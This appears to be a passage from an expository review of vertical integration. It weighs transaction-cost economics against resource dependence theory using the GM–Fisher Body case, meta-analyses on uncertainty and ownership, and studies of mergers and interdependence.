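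The result depends on the ownership costs in the last column. If turbulence also raised the cost of ownership from 12 to 25, as Coase's remark about price changes suggests it might, the manufacturer would still use contracts even in the bottom row. The theory's prediction therefore holds only if uncertainty raises the cost of contracts more than the cost of management, which is an empirical question.

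Williamson noted that firms can also reduce the amount exposed by redesigning a product to need less specialized equipment, at some loss of performance. The manufacturer thus has a remedy besides writing a better contract or buying the supplier.

In resource dependence theory, by contrast, dependence alone gives the manufacturer a motive for control, even without a specific investment. Dependence can arise from tooling, but also from a patent, a mineral deposit or a government licence.

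### Buying a supplier in order to forecast

Kenneth Arrow's *Vertical Integration and Communication* (1975) gives a reason for ownership that does not depend on hold-up. In Arrow's model, a firm has to choose its equipment before it knows how plentiful its raw material will be. The producers of the material find out sooner, so a firm that buys one gets earlier information about supply and can choose its equipment accordingly. Buying a producer does not let the firm influence the price, because the material still trades on a competitive market. Each additional producer it buys improves its forecast of supply, so the search for information could concentrate an industry that would otherwise stay competitive.

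A firm that pays its supplier for information may get a biased forecast, because the supplier may gain by predicting a shortage, so that customers order early and pay more. Owning the supplier weakens that motive. Coase had earlier used the option of buying information as an objection to Frank Knight, an economist who explained firms partly by some people's better judgement about the future. Coase argued that those people could sell their advice.

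Arrow's argument complicates the choice between forecasting and control, because the firm takes control of a supplier in order to forecast better. The purchase alone doesn't show whether the buyer wanted a better forecast or control itself, but what the buyer does next is better evidence. A firm that wants only information can buy one of several producers and keep trading with the rest, while a firm that fears being cut off will want enough capacity to meet its own needs.

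### General Motors and Fisher Body

Economists have argued about hold-up mostly through one case, General Motors' (GM's) purchase of Fisher Body in 1926. Fisher made closed car bodies, which were replacing open ones. According to Klein and colleagues, GM agreed in 1919 to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years. This protected Fisher, because GM could otherwise have demanded lower prices once Fisher had invested in the equipment. To protect GM, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6%, excluding interest on capital from the cost, and barred Fisher from charging GM more than it charged others for similar bodies.

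Demand for closed bodies then grew much faster than expected. In the hold-up story, as Klein later developed it, the price formula now rewarded waste, because Fisher earned another 17.6 cents on every extra dollar it spent on wages or transport. Fisher therefore used too much labour and refused to put its plants near GM's. By 1924 GM found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it bought Fisher.

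*The holdup game* (2020) reports Coase's opinion that this example became famous only after he cast doubt on hold-up at a conference in 1987. His doubts dated from 1932. In March of that year, as a student touring American factories, he described the tooling problem in a letter to a friend, but by May he had largely given up the idea because businessmen told him that contracts could deal with it. He was also impressed by A. O. Smith, a maker of car frames. Much of its machinery was specific to GM, its main customer, yet the two companies worked together harmoniously for decades without merging.

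Coase examined the Fisher case using company papers and the record of an antitrust suit, and found that much of the accepted story was wrong. GM had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, although a voting trust left the Fisher brothers in charge until October 1924. The body plants that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 were close to GM's assembly plants, and GM paid for at least one of them. The claim that the plants were distant was based on testimony by GM's president, Alfred Sloan, that was about who should put up the capital. By 1924 three of the brothers sat on GM's board, and Coase thought it ludicrous that they would have cheated a company they were helping to run.

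Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, used much of the same evidence to argue that in 1919 GM wanted the Fisher brothers themselves, because it knew little about making closed bodies. It tried to hire four of them, but they refused. Ford had given Fisher its largest order yet for closed bodies, and investors in Cleveland were negotiating a partnership with Fisher. GM bought its stake for $27.6 million and had the Cleveland plan dropped. In 1924, when the brothers' employment contracts were about to expire, GM kept them by tying their pay to its results.

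Freeland gives several reasons for the final purchase. GM wanted to settle where new body plants would go and who would finance them. It had begun to bring out new models every year, so it needed to design bodies and chassis together. It worried that Fisher's other shareholders might sell to someone unfriendly. It also wanted to keep Fisher's capacity from competitors. In 1925 Chevrolet, a GM division, was losing sales because it didn't have enough bodies, while Fisher expanded a plant to serve Chrysler.

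Others also rejected the hold-up story. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, concluded that the two companies had a trusting relationship before the merger. According to *Coase and the Myth of Fisher Body* (Organizations and Markets, 2006), they thought merging improved the coordination of production and inventories, while another group of researchers emphasizes collaborative learning.

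Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, answered with a narrower claim. He accepted that the contract had worked well until 1924 and counted twelve of Fisher's fourteen new assembly plants as near GM's. The arrangement broke down in 1925, when GM's demand jumped and Fisher refused to invest in an important plant at Flint, Michigan. In the terms of the tooling example, Fisher now stood to gain more from cheating than the relationship was worth. On this reading, uncertainty caused harm because the contract had not provided for the surprise jump in demand, and GM bought Fisher to escape the rigidity of a long contract.

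Both sides agree that the companies quarrelled over Flint, but they disagree about why. Freeland points out that Fisher already had its largest plant in Detroit, 57 miles away, where it also served other customers. The brothers' pay now depended on GM's success, and with the voting trust gone GM could have outvoted them. Two historians of the company believed that the cost-plus formula had ended in 1924, in which case shipping bodies from Detroit would have earned Fisher no extra profit, but Freeland could not confirm this. But even Coase observed that Fisher had large shareholders with no interest in GM's fortunes, so Fisher's interests did not always match GM's. Truth on the Market's *Klein v. Coase III* (2007) records a further exchange, in which Coase again denied any hold-up and Klein again replied.

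Archival records refute the 1978 account, in which the plants were distant and the relationship had already broken down by 1924. The records do support a dispute over one plant, which may have involved some hard bargaining. But hold-up was probably not the main reason for the merger, given GM's voting power and the brothers' pay.

Freeland found that the brothers held up GM only after they had become its employees. Buying Fisher's presses did not give GM ownership of what the brothers knew. GM had paid $136 million in its own stock for shares with a market value of $92.3 million. Sloan had vetoed a plan to force the price down because it might have driven the brothers away. This fits Pfeffer and Salancik's account of power inside organizations.

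### Efficiency or power

Resource dependence theory and transaction-cost economics can both explain the Fisher case. In 1919 GM's leaders were afraid to leave their most critical supplier free to refuse a new contract, and by 1925 they wanted to deny it to competitors, which sounds like resource dependence. But the brothers' scarce knowledge was also a kind of specialized asset, and new yearly models made it harder to coordinate by contract. Bresnahan and Levin (2012), in *Vertical Integration and Market Structure*, observe that all the rival accounts fit the broad claims of transaction-cost economics, and that this breadth makes the theory useful for organizing history but also hard to reject.

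The theories differ on the purpose of a merger. For Williamson, a merger reduces waste, which creates a gain that buyer and seller can share. In resource dependence theory, it changes who makes the decisions, and a firm may want that even if the combined business is less efficient. Chassagnon and Baudry (2012) object that Williamson's theory relies on power, though he refuses to include power in it. They have a point, since specific tooling gives the manufacturer power over the supplier in Emerson's sense, and a hold-up is the use of that power.

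Economists reasonably reply, however, that a powerful supplier's owners will not sell cheaply. If the supplier can charge the manufacturer an extra 20 a year, its owners will want the purchase price to include the value of all those future payments, so the manufacturer pays for that power all at once instead of each year. A profit-seeking firm therefore needs another reason to buy. It might value steadier supplies or hope to shut out competitors, or its managers might be pursuing their own interests.

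The best test for distinguishing the theories would be a supplier that is hard to replace but uses ordinary equipment. Suppose one company holds the only licence to sell a standard solvent, which it makes in tanks that could serve any buyer. The manufacturer's plant can run on other solvents, but at a higher cost. Klein and colleagues distinguish this situation from hold-up because the licence lets the seller charge a monopoly price, but neither side has invested in equipment that only the other can use. Under transaction-cost economics, the manufacturer therefore has no reason to buy the solvent company, even if deliveries are unpredictable, whereas under resource dependence theory it has a strong reason, which grows stronger as deliveries become less predictable.

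A researcher would still have to rule out other motives. When a monopolist sells to a firm that also has market power, prices can end up too high to maximize their joint profit. A merger fixes this, although Klein and colleagues thought a contract could too. The researcher would also have to measure the scarcity of suppliers separately from the specificity of their equipment. Showing that firms merge with their trading partners is not enough. Ahern and Harford (2014), in *The Importance of Industry Links in Merger Waves*, found that mergers follow trade between industries, more strongly where research spending is high, but they did not claim to separate the motives.

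## Does uncertainty lead firms to own their suppliers?

Only some kinds of uncertainty lead firms to own their suppliers. Firms tend to bring work in-house when they cannot tell whether an outsider is doing it properly. Unpredictable demand is almost unrelated to ownership, and fast-changing technology may favour buying from outsiders.

Most of the evidence comes from tests of transaction-cost economics. In a typical study, researchers take a set of parts or services that firms need, measure how uncertain each exchange is, and check whether the firm makes the item or buys it. They usually distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. Volume uncertainty means the firm can't forecast how much of the item it will need. Technological uncertainty means it can't forecast the item's technical requirements, such as whether next year's model will take a different part. Both are close to what Milliken called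 state uncertainty. Behavioural uncertainty means the firm has difficulty verifying that a partner has kept an agreement, for example that a supplier tested every part. An inspection might reduce behavioural uncertainty, but a better market forecast wouldn't.

Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar (2006) argue in *Make, buy, or ally* that volume uncertainty should favour ownership, because a manufacturer that owns its supplier can order it to slow down when sales fall. They expect behavioural uncertainty to favour ownership too, because the owner can look at the supplier's test records at any time. Technological uncertainty should favour the market, because a firm that buys from outsiders can leave a supplier whose methods have fallen behind.

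### Pooling hundreds of studies

Geyskens and her co-authors tested these predictions with a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives larger samples more weight. They combined 200 studies with a total sample of about 91,000. Crook, Combs and colleagues did the same with 143 studies and about 102,000 observations in *Organizing Around Transaction Costs* (2013). They searched the reference lists of earlier reviews, including Geyskens's 2006 analysis, so the two analyses share some evidence and are not independent.

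| Feature of the exchange | Geyskens and colleagues: effect on choosing authority over the market | Crook and colleagues: correlation with degree of integration |
|---|---|---|
| Volume uncertainty | 0.07 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Technological uncertainty | −0.14 | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Behavioural uncertainty | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Asset specificity | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Positive numbers mean that firms moved away from ordinary market purchases. The left column holds the other features constant and the right one gives simple correlations, so the two are not strictly comparable. All the effects are small. The largest, 0.24, corresponds to about 6% of the variation in how firms organize their exchanges.

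The results are clearest for behavioural uncertainty. In both analyses, firms rely less on the market when they have trouble judging a partner's work. This fits Arrow's idea that firms buy suppliers partly for information, although here the information is about what the supplier is doing now and has little to do with future prices.

The result for volume uncertainty depends on what counts as control. Geyskens and colleagues treated contracts that let one firm direct another as equivalent to ownership. When they separated the two, volume uncertainty had a correlation of 0.15 with such contracts and only 0.02 with ownership. Crook and colleagues found a similar split, with 0.22 for hybrids (alliances, franchises and joint ventures) and −0.05 for full ownership. Swings in demand therefore seem to lead firms to form closer ties with their suppliers without buying them. The reason may be that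 managers worry about idle capacity, because a manufacturer that owns its supplier has to pay for the idle plant when orders fall.

However, the figure for hybrids comes from only three studies. It also seems to conflict with another result in the 2006 analysis, in which volume uncertainty made firms less likely to choose informal partnerships over the market (−0.24). Williamson had expected this, because partners who must agree on every change adapt slowly. The two results are compatible if unsteady demand favours partnerships with clear rules about who decides and works against those based on trust. There are too few studies to tell whether it does.

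The evidence on technological uncertainty is weaker than the −0.14 suggests. The simple correlation was −0.08 and came from seven samples. It grew in the full model because exchanges with uncertain technology also tended to involve specific assets, which make ownership more likely, and the model controls for their effect. Geyskens and colleagues also estimated that about three studies were missing because journals prefer positive results, and adding them would halve the simple correlation to −0.04. Crook and colleagues found no relationship across 17 studies. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that technological uncertainty doesn't generally lead firms to choose ownership, and weak evidence that it makes ownership less likely.

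The results also vary widely between studies. For volume uncertainty, the average correlation with hierarchy in the 2006 analysis was 0.04, but the underlying correlations had a standard deviation of 0.14, so the relationship is probably positive in some settings and negative in others. Geyskens and her co-authors checked whether the studies' dates, countries, industries or methods explained the differences and found no consistent pattern.

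### Uncertainty with and without specific assets

Williamson's theory makes a narrower prediction than the one tested in the table. In the earlier numerical example, turbulence gave the manufacturer a reason to buy its supplier only when specialized tooling put a lot of money at risk. Uncertainty should therefore lead firms to buy their suppliers only when asset specificity is high. Statisticians call this kind of joint effect an interaction.

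Only 21 of the studies in the 2006 analysis reported a test for interactions, and 10 of them found a significant one. That is many more than chance would produce, since only about one test in twenty should come out significant if interactions did not exist. Geyskens and colleagues took the result as a failure to support the theory because they wrongly compared it with an even split. It is still not strong support, since researchers may have left out tests that found nothing, and the tally does not show whether the significant interactions ran in the direction Williamson predicted.

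If uncertainty leads firms to own their suppliers even where assets are generic, hold-up cannot be the reason, and resource dependence becomes a more plausible explanation. Geyskens and colleagues acknowledged that a firm with specific assets might integrate either to save on contracting costs or to reduce its dependence, and that they could not tell which from their data. They recommended asking managers directly about their motives. In *The impact of empirical tests of transaction cost economics on the debate*, Carter and Hodgson (2006) re-examined the most prominent studies against Williamson's own predictions and found that few unambiguously supported his theory.

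### How often the predictions succeed

Before either meta-analysis, David and Han (2004) used a simpler method called vote counting in *A systematic assessment of the empirical support for transaction cost economics*. They counted how many of 308 statistical tests from 63 articles supported the theory. They found fairly good support for the predictions about asset specificity but relatively little for those about uncertainty. They also found that researchers disagreed about how to measure the theory's main concepts, with 27 different measures of asset specificity alone.

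Critics argued that vote counts are unreliable because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Newbert, David and Han replied in *Rarely pure and never simple* (2014). They accepted that meta-analysis is better for estimating how strong an effect is, but argued that a vote count has a different purpose, which is to measure how often a prediction survives a test. Predictions from transaction-cost economics did so 47% of the time, or 49% when larger studies were given more weight.

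Newbert and colleagues also showed how much the reliability of a vote count depends on sample size. If a medium-sized effect exists, a count of ten studies with ten observations each would detect it only 1.5% of the time, while a count of fifty studies with fifty observations each would detect it 87.6% of the time. Most samples in business strategy research have more than fifty observations, so they considered the criticism overstated.

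Their defence works less well for uncertainty, where the effects are so small. If the true correlation between volume uncertainty and integration were 0.07, only about one in ten studies with 100 observations would find it significant. We would therefore expect few significant results whether the effect was weak or absent. The 47% figure also covers all the theory's predictions and leaves out tests that journals never published. But meta-analysis can produce a precise average from studies that measured different things, and this literature uses "uncertainty" for things as different as volatile sales and a partner's hidden shortcuts.

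### An experiment on the source of uncertainty

The three standard categories describe what a firm is uncertain about. Sutcliffe and Zaheer (1998), in *Uncertainty in the transaction environment*, suspected that earlier results conflicted because the source of the uncertainty also matters. Primary uncertainty comes from outside events, such as natural disasters or changes in taste. Competitive uncertainty comes from what rivals might do, and supplier uncertainty from what the supplier might do.

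In an experiment with 308 managers, supplier uncertainty made them more likely to favour vertical integration, while primary and competitive uncertainty made them less likely to. The effect of each type of uncertainty did not depend on the other two.

Buying a supplier gives a firm control over the supplier's decisions, so it helps only when those decisions are the source of the uncertainty. If a manufacturer fears that its supplier will raise prices or favour another customer, buying the supplier largely removes the danger. If it fears an earthquake, buying the supplier does not reduce the risk, and the manufacturer would also have to pay for any repairs. A trade conflict falls between these cases. Owning a factory abroad stops the factory's managers from selling to somebody else, but a new tariff or export ban will apply no matter who owns the factory. A firm that worries about tariffs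 gets more protection from a second source in another country, whether or not it owns that source.

The experiment is useful because the researchers controlled the uncertainty that managers faced, which is not possible in field studies. But the managers' decision was hypothetical. They did not have to pay for a supplier, run it afterwards or explain the purchase to shareholders, so the results are better evidence of how managers reason than of how often firms buy their suppliers.

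Still, these findings agree with the pooled studies, in which behavioural uncertainty, the kind most closely tied to a partner's conduct, was also the kind most consistently linked to integration. They also fit resource dependence theory, since Pfeffer and Salancik were mainly concerned with outsiders who have discretion over something critical to the firm. Neither theory gives a firm much reason to buy a supplier in response to uncertainty that no partner controls, such as the weather.

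### Ownership as a bet on one technology

Balakrishnan and Wernerfelt (1986), in *Technical change, competition and vertical integration*, gave an early explanation of why technological uncertainty might discourage ownership. They agreed that uncertainty generally makes integration more useful, but made an exception for the possibility that a technology will become obsolete. They modeled how frequent technical change and strong competition jointly affect the best level of integration, and reported that data from 93 industries very strongly supported the model's predictions.

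Suppose, as an invented example, that the manufacturer can build its own parts plant for 60 and save 10 a year by avoiding haggling and delays with an outside supplier. The plant has no other use. If the production process stays current for ten years, the plant saves 100 and is worth building. If a new process replaces it after four years, the plant saves only 40 and the manufacturer loses 20.

In that example, a short life makes ownership a bad investment even if the manufacturer knows exactly when the new process will arrive. Uncertainty about the date adds a reason to wait. Suppose the current process is equally likely to last two years or ten. If the manufacturer builds a plant now, it saves 60 on average, which just covers the cost. Alternatively, it can buy from an outsider for the first two years. If the process is still in use after that, the manufacturer builds the plant and gains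 20, because the remaining eight years of savings are worth 80. If the process has been replaced, the manufacturer doesn't build and loses nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 10 on average, compared with zero for building at once.

This is the logic of real options theory, in which the chance to invest later has value that a firm gives up by investing now. Crook and colleagues used the theory to explain why unsteady demand goes with hybrids more than with ownership, since a joint venture lets a firm learn about a market or technology without paying for a whole plant. They were surprised that technological uncertainty did not clearly follow the same pattern, because most research on real options had focused on technology. One possible reason is that firms sometimes gain by investing early, for instance to build skills or keep competitors out, and these cases may offset those in which firms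 wait.

The argument also has a problem, because an outside supplier's equipment will become obsolete too, and the supplier will charge for that risk if it can. Buying from outside protects the manufacturer only if the supplier can bear the risk at a lower cost. A supplier with fifty customers may be able to keep using its old equipment for those that are slow to change. A supplier that has built tooling for a single customer cannot, so it will either demand a higher price or insist on a long contract, which ties the manufacturer to the old technology almost as firmly as ownership.

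Crook and colleagues noted that transaction-cost economics can also be adjusted to predict hybrids, as real options theory does, if managers respond to uncertainty partly by wanting to change suppliers quickly. It is reasonable to predict ownership when firms need to coordinate changes and looser ties when they need to switch partners, but researchers can test this only if they measure which of these needs a firm has before they look at what it chose.

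### Owned suppliers that mostly serve others

If firms buy suppliers to secure their inputs, those suppliers should send much of their output to their new owners. Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson (2014), in *Vertical Integration and Input Flows*, checked this for the goods-producing part of the American economy. They looked at firms that owned both an "upstream" plant, in an industry that makes some input, and a "downstream" plant, in an industry that uses it. Roughly half the upstream plants reported no shipments to the downstream plants of the same firm.

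*Vertical Integration and Input Flows* combines the Economic Census, which covers every establishment in the private non-farm economy, with a survey of a random sample of plants and their shipments. In a slide presentation with the same title, the median plant sent about 3% of its shipments to other parts of its own firm. Another version of the work gives 0.4%. The share was low across industries and under several ways of measuring it.

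*Why Do Firms Own Production Chains?*, a working paper by Atalay, Hortaçsu and Syverson, suggests that firms own chains of production mainly to share intangible inputs, such as management skill. It reports that a plant begins to resemble its new owner in several ways after it changes owners. On this view, a car maker that owns an iron mine may be sharing its managers and methods with the mine while using little of the iron.

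The finding is a serious problem for any theory that treats securing supply as the usual reason for vertical ownership, but it is less damaging than it looks. First, the figures measure the share of the supplier's output that goes to the owner, while security depends on the share of the owner's needs that the supplier meets. A small manufacturer that buys a large chemical plant could take all the solvent it needs and still leave 97% of the output for others. Second, an owned supplier can serve as insurance, selling to anyone in normal years and giving its owner priority in a shortage. Third, a firm can get information from a supplier it owns without receiving any goods from it. In Arrow's model, a firm that buys a raw-material producer still trades in the open market.

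If a plant never ships anything to the firm that owns it, even in a shortage, the firm could own it to get information but not to secure supplies. Researchers could test the security explanation by following the same plants through a shortage. Internal shipments should jump when outside supplies fail if firms buy suppliers for security, but should change much less if firms mainly share management skill with their plants.

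Even where secure supply is vital, owning the supplier is only one way to get it. A coal-fired power station beside a mine is a standard example of asset specificity, because the station is expensive, lasts for decades and burns a particular type of coal. Bresnahan and Levin point out that some of these stations own the mine while others have long contracts with it, and that there is little evidence that those that own the mine perform better.

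### Why thicker markets reduce the need for ownership

In the late twentieth century many large companies stopped making their own inputs, even though foreign competition and new electronics made demand and technology hard to predict. This counts against the idea that uncertainty leads directly to ownership.

Langlois (2003), in *The vanishing hand*, tried to explain the change without rejecting the best-known account of how big companies arose, which came from the business historian Alfred Chandler. Chandler had described how salaried managers took over the coordination of production in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and he called management a "visible hand", in contrast to the invisible hand of the market. Langlois argued that the integrated company was a temporary stage in a much longer process, in which work becomes more specialized as markets grow.

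The new factories of the period Chandler studied could produce goods in enormous quantities, but only if materials arrived steadily. In the 2001 version of *The Vanishing Hand*, Langlois attributed the rise of managers to an imbalance between what these factories required and what markets at the time could deliver. A firm that needed a thousand identical parts a day might find no one able to supply them and have to make them itself. As markets grew and coordination technology improved, specialists appeared who could supply what firms needed, and central management of every stage of production lost its advantage.

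In a post for Organizations and Markets, *Vertical (Dis)integration and Technological Change* (2012), Langlois applied the argument to technical change. Technical change leads firms to integrate when markets are thin, with few possible trading partners, and the institutions that support trade are weak. This is especially true of systemic change, which alters several connected parts at once. A manufacturer that wants to introduce a new engine, gearbox and chassis together can more easily instruct three divisions than persuade three suppliers, each of whom might wait for the others. When markets are thick, technical change has the opposite effect, because the manufacturer can choose among specialists competing to improve each part.

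This could explain why the pooled studies found so little. If technological uncertainty raises integration in thin markets and lowers it in thick ones, a study that mixes the two will find an average effect near zero. The argument also fits resource dependence theory, although it uses different terms. A thick market has many alternative suppliers, which in Emerson's terms reduces the manufacturer's dependence on any one of them.

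Bresnahan and Levin emphasize that the thickness of a market, meaning its supply of independent partners, depends partly on what firms decide. If every car maker owns its parts supplier, a new independent supplier has nobody to sell to, and the market stays thin. Once a few car makers start buying from independent suppliers, those specialists can grow and become cheaper, which gives the remaining car makers a reason to follow. Two industries with the same technology and the same uncertainty could therefore end up organized in opposite ways, with firms owning their suppliers in one and buying from independent ones in the other.

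Constance Helfat, whose work is described in Tuck School of Business' *What Managers Can Learn From the Microchip Industry*, noted that lean specialized firms had not pushed out large integrated ones, though academics had long expected them to. In Helfat's account, a successful new technology usually becomes standardized, and firms that only manufacture can then enter and compete on cost. Integrated firms still have room whenever the next technology arrives, because there are no agreed standards yet that would let separate companies work on it easily.

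AI developers face the same choice over the chips that run their models. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips but pay outside companies to manufacture them. The evidence above suggests a reason for this partial integration. Designing chips gives a developer an alternative to the leading chip sellers, and so some bargaining power with them. A chip factory would require far more capital, which the developer could lose if manufacturing methods changed or demand fell. The developer is still dependent, but on the manufacturer instead. Data centres are somewhat safer to own, since the building and its power connection can outlast several generations of chips, but they could still sit empty if demand for AI fell short of expectations.

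### Firms partly choose the uncertainty they face

Nearly all of these studies compare firms or exchanges that differ in many ways besides uncertainty, because researchers don't assign firms to volatile or calm markets. An industry with fast-changing technology may also be young, with few suppliers and large profits, and any of these could affect whether firms integrate.

Firms also influence how uncertain their exchanges are. The manufacturer can design its product around a standard part that many suppliers understand, or around a custom part whose cost and quality are hard to judge. If it has already decided to make the part itself, it has less reason to avoid the custom design. Researchers would then find uncertainty and ownership together, even though the decision to own came before the uncertainty. Bresnahan and Levin make the same point about transaction-cost research in general, which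 often treats features of an exchange as given when firms have chosen them.

Ownership may also lower the behavioural uncertainty that managers report in questionnaires, because they can see the records of a supplier their firm owns. This would make the measured effect of behavioural uncertainty on ownership smaller than the true one. The measured effect could also be too large, because firms probably keep their most important work in-house, and important work is often complex and hard to evaluate. Part of the correlation of 0.24 may therefore reflect importance rather than uncertainty.

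Finally, a correlation between uncertainty and ownership is weak evidence of how much firms gain by owning suppliers in response to it. Bresnahan and Levin complain that hardly any studies connect the decision to integrate with the costs firms incurred. Both meta-analyses do report a link with performance. In the 2013 meta-analysis, firms that organized their exchanges as the theory recommends did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.13, but that estimate comes from five studies.

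Better evidence would come from events that made supplies less certain for some firms but not for similar ones. If a port closed unexpectedly, for example, researchers could compare manufacturers that relied on it with those that used another port, and see which group bought more suppliers over the next few years. They would still need to separate the effect of fearing future closures from the effect of the immediate losses, which might leave the affected firms without enough money to buy a supplier.

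Some researchers have compared the same operations before and after a change of ownership, which removes differences that stay fixed over time. *Product Variety and Vertical Integration* follows about 300 distribution centres of a large soft-drink bottler that became part of the company supplying its concentrate. The setting was highly uncertain because the drinks came in many varieties. It reports that coordination improved within the merged firm, whose two halves now had similar incentives and less reason to hide information from each other, but got worse for rival concentrate producers whose drinks the bottler also distributed. The comparison can't establish whether uncertainty caused the purchase, and the concentrate producer presumably chose a bottler it expected to work well with.

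## Do mergers, alliances and shared directors give a firm control over rivals and partners?

Firms merge, form alliances and share directors more often when they depend on other parties, but the link is weak. Mergers also don't clearly leave a firm freer to make its own decisions. Unlike the make-or-buy studies, research on mergers and alliances mostly measures how much one party depends on another.

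### Mergers follow trade between industries

Resource dependence theory had its first large test before the 1978 book appeared. Pfeffer (1972), in *Merger as a response to organizational interdependence*, reasoned that if firms merge to control what they depend on, industries that trade heavily with each other should also merge often. A reader's summary of a later re-analysis, *Finkelstein 1997* (2019), describes the test. Pfeffer took 854 large American mergers completed between 1948 and 1969 and sorted the firms into broad manufacturing industries. For each industry, he compared the share of its mergers that involved each other industry with the share of its 1947 trade that did. Using shares removed the effect of stock-market booms, which raise the number of mergers everywhere. The correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.97, depending on the industry.

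The high correlations were partly an artefact, because Pfeffer included mergers between firms in the same broad industry. Suppose an industry does 40% of its trade and 50% of its mergers within its own category, and spreads the rest roughly at random over nineteen others. The correlation between trade and mergers will be above 0.9 because of that one extreme point, even though trade doesn't help predict which of the other industries its firms will merge with. Many mergers within a category are also probably between competitors, and the argument that firms merge to secure supplies doesn't apply to those.

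Finkelstein (1997), in *Interindustry merger patterns and resource dependence*, repeated Pfeffer's analysis and got very similar correlations, then applied stricter methods. When he separated out the mergers within industries, he found that including them had inflated the effect by a factor of 2.5 with 20 industries, and by more than 3 with 51 narrower ones. The effect was still statistically significant, but Finkelstein judged its explanatory power "greatly diminished".

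Finkelstein also followed the pattern over eight periods up to 1992. Trade significantly predicted mergers in five of them, though it explained only a small percentage of the variation. He had expected the effect to fade as firms finished absorbing the partners they worried about, but some of the strongest results came after 1977. The effect was stronger when the buyers' industry was concentrated in a few firms. The results also partly supported the idea that the effect would weaken between 1962 and 1974, when the courts were strictest about mergers with suppliers and competitors.

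These results are all about industries, while the theory is about firms. Davis and Cobb warn that a pattern among groups need not hold among their members. In their example, American states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, although immigrants were less literate on average than the native-born. Similarly, chemical and textile companies might often trade and merge with each other without any company buying its own supplier.

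More than one motive could also explain the link that Ahern and Harford found between trade and mergers across industries. The link remained after they controlled for the industries' size, stock-market returns and concentration, and they read it as consistent with transaction-cost theories. A firm may also find it easier to value a company it already deals with.

### Why a strong partner refuses to merge

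The volume of trade between two firms doesn't show which of them needs the other more. Casciaro and Piskorski argued that earlier researchers had therefore confused power imbalance with mutual dependence, although the two have opposite effects on mergers.

Suppose a manufacturer badly needs its supplier, but the supplier could easily replace the manufacturer. The manufacturer keeps losing negotiations over price and delivery, and buying the supplier would end those negotiations. It therefore has a strong motive for what Casciaro and Piskorski call constraint absorption, which means removing a dependence by acquiring the party one depends on.

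The supplier has as much reason to refuse a merger as the manufacturer has to want one. It gets favourable terms because it is independent and can threaten to sell elsewhere, and a merger would end its independence and remove that threat. It also has little to fear from the manufacturer, so a merger would add little to its security. The manufacturer is therefore unable to absorb the supplier, even though it has a motive to do so.

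If the supplier needs the manufacturer just as badly, each can seriously harm the other, and both would gain from a steadier relationship. An example with invented numbers shows the two effects separately.

| Manufacturer's dependence on supplier | Supplier's dependence on manufacturer | Power imbalance | Mutual dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 14 |

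Casciaro and Piskorski's argument implies that the firms in the top row are the least likely to merge. The firms in the middle row have the same mutual dependence but no imbalance, so neither firm would give up an advantage by merging. The firms in the bottom row are as unequal as those in the top row, but the supplier has much more to lose if the relationship fails than the supplier in the top row does.

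A simple formula shows why earlier studies could reach conflicting results. Let *a* be the weaker party's dependence and *b* the stronger party's. If each unit of mutual dependence raises the chance of a merger by α, and each unit of imbalance lowers it by β, the total effect is

α(a + b) − β(a − b) = (α − β)a + (α + β)b

The weaker party's dependence on the stronger both raises and lowers the chance of a merger, and the two effects may cancel out. The stronger party's dependence on the weaker only raises it. A researcher could therefore find a clear effect when measuring the stronger party's dependence but none when measuring the weaker party's.

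Casciaro and Piskorski studied mergers between industries among American public companies from 1985 to 2000. They found that mutual dependence was a key driver of these mergers and that power imbalance was an obstacle. An earlier paper, *Merger Strategies as a Response to Bilateral Market Power* (Galbraith and Stiles, 1984), examined 1,976 mergers in 11 manufacturing industries and concluded that the balance of power between buyers and sellers helps determine merger behaviour.

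If this is right, a firm is least able to gain control by merger when it most needs that control. It may have to rely on milder measures, such as finding a second supplier, and even these can be easier for powerful firms. A textbook chapter by Scott and Davis (2007), *How Do Organizations Manage Their Relations with Other Organizations*, describes Baker's finding that powerful companies loosened their ties to their main investment bank and cultivated others, while weaker companies had to keep relying on one.

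Powerful firms may refuse mergers to protect their autonomy, but the result has other possible explanations. The owners of a powerful firm may demand a high price. A strong firm also has little reason to buy a weak one, because it already gets most of what it wants without taking on the weak firm's debts and staff. Each of these explanations predicts fewer mergers between unequal partners. To choose between them, a researcher would need records of failed offers as well as completed mergers.

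Greater power may not even be profitable. Piskorski and Casciaro argued in *When more power makes you worse off* (2006) that when two parties depend heavily on each other, an imbalance of power makes the exchange seem unfair and they trade less. The stronger party can then take a larger share and still earn less. For example, 70% of a gain of 60 is less than half of a gain of 100. Data on profit rates in American industries from 1977 to 1992 supported the prediction. For firms in such relationships, a merger that mainly shifts the balance of power in their favor could therefore reduce their profits.

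### What the pooled evidence shows about autonomy

The broadest test of the theory is a meta-analysis by Drees and Heugens (2013), *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*. They asked whether firms that depend more on other organizations form more ties, and whether those ties are associated with greater autonomy, meaning freedom to decide how to use their own resources regardless of partners' demands.

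The table gives their estimates as path coefficients. A coefficient of 0.08 means that when the first variable is one standard deviation higher, the second is 0.08 standard deviations higher, with the firm's age, size and some other features held constant. "In-sourcing" means building the ability to make something in-house.

| Arrangement | Effect of dependence on forming it | Effect of forming it on autonomy |
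|---|---|---|
| Shared directors | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Alliances | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Joint ventures | 0.07 | −0.01 (not significant) |
| In-sourcing | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Mergers and acquisitions | 0.09 | 0.00 (not significant) |

These figures come from the accepted manuscript, which counts 147 tests. The published article counts 157 and draws the same main conclusions, but its coefficients may differ slightly.

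Dependence predicts all five arrangements, as Pfeffer and Salancik would expect, but only weakly. The simple correlations run from 0.08 to 0.17, so dependence accounts for at most about 3% of the variation in any of them. Drees and Heugens point out that effects in other theories of organization are about as small. The make-or-buy studies do show similarly small effects, but that doesn't make resource dependence theory any more useful for predicting what a particular firm will do.

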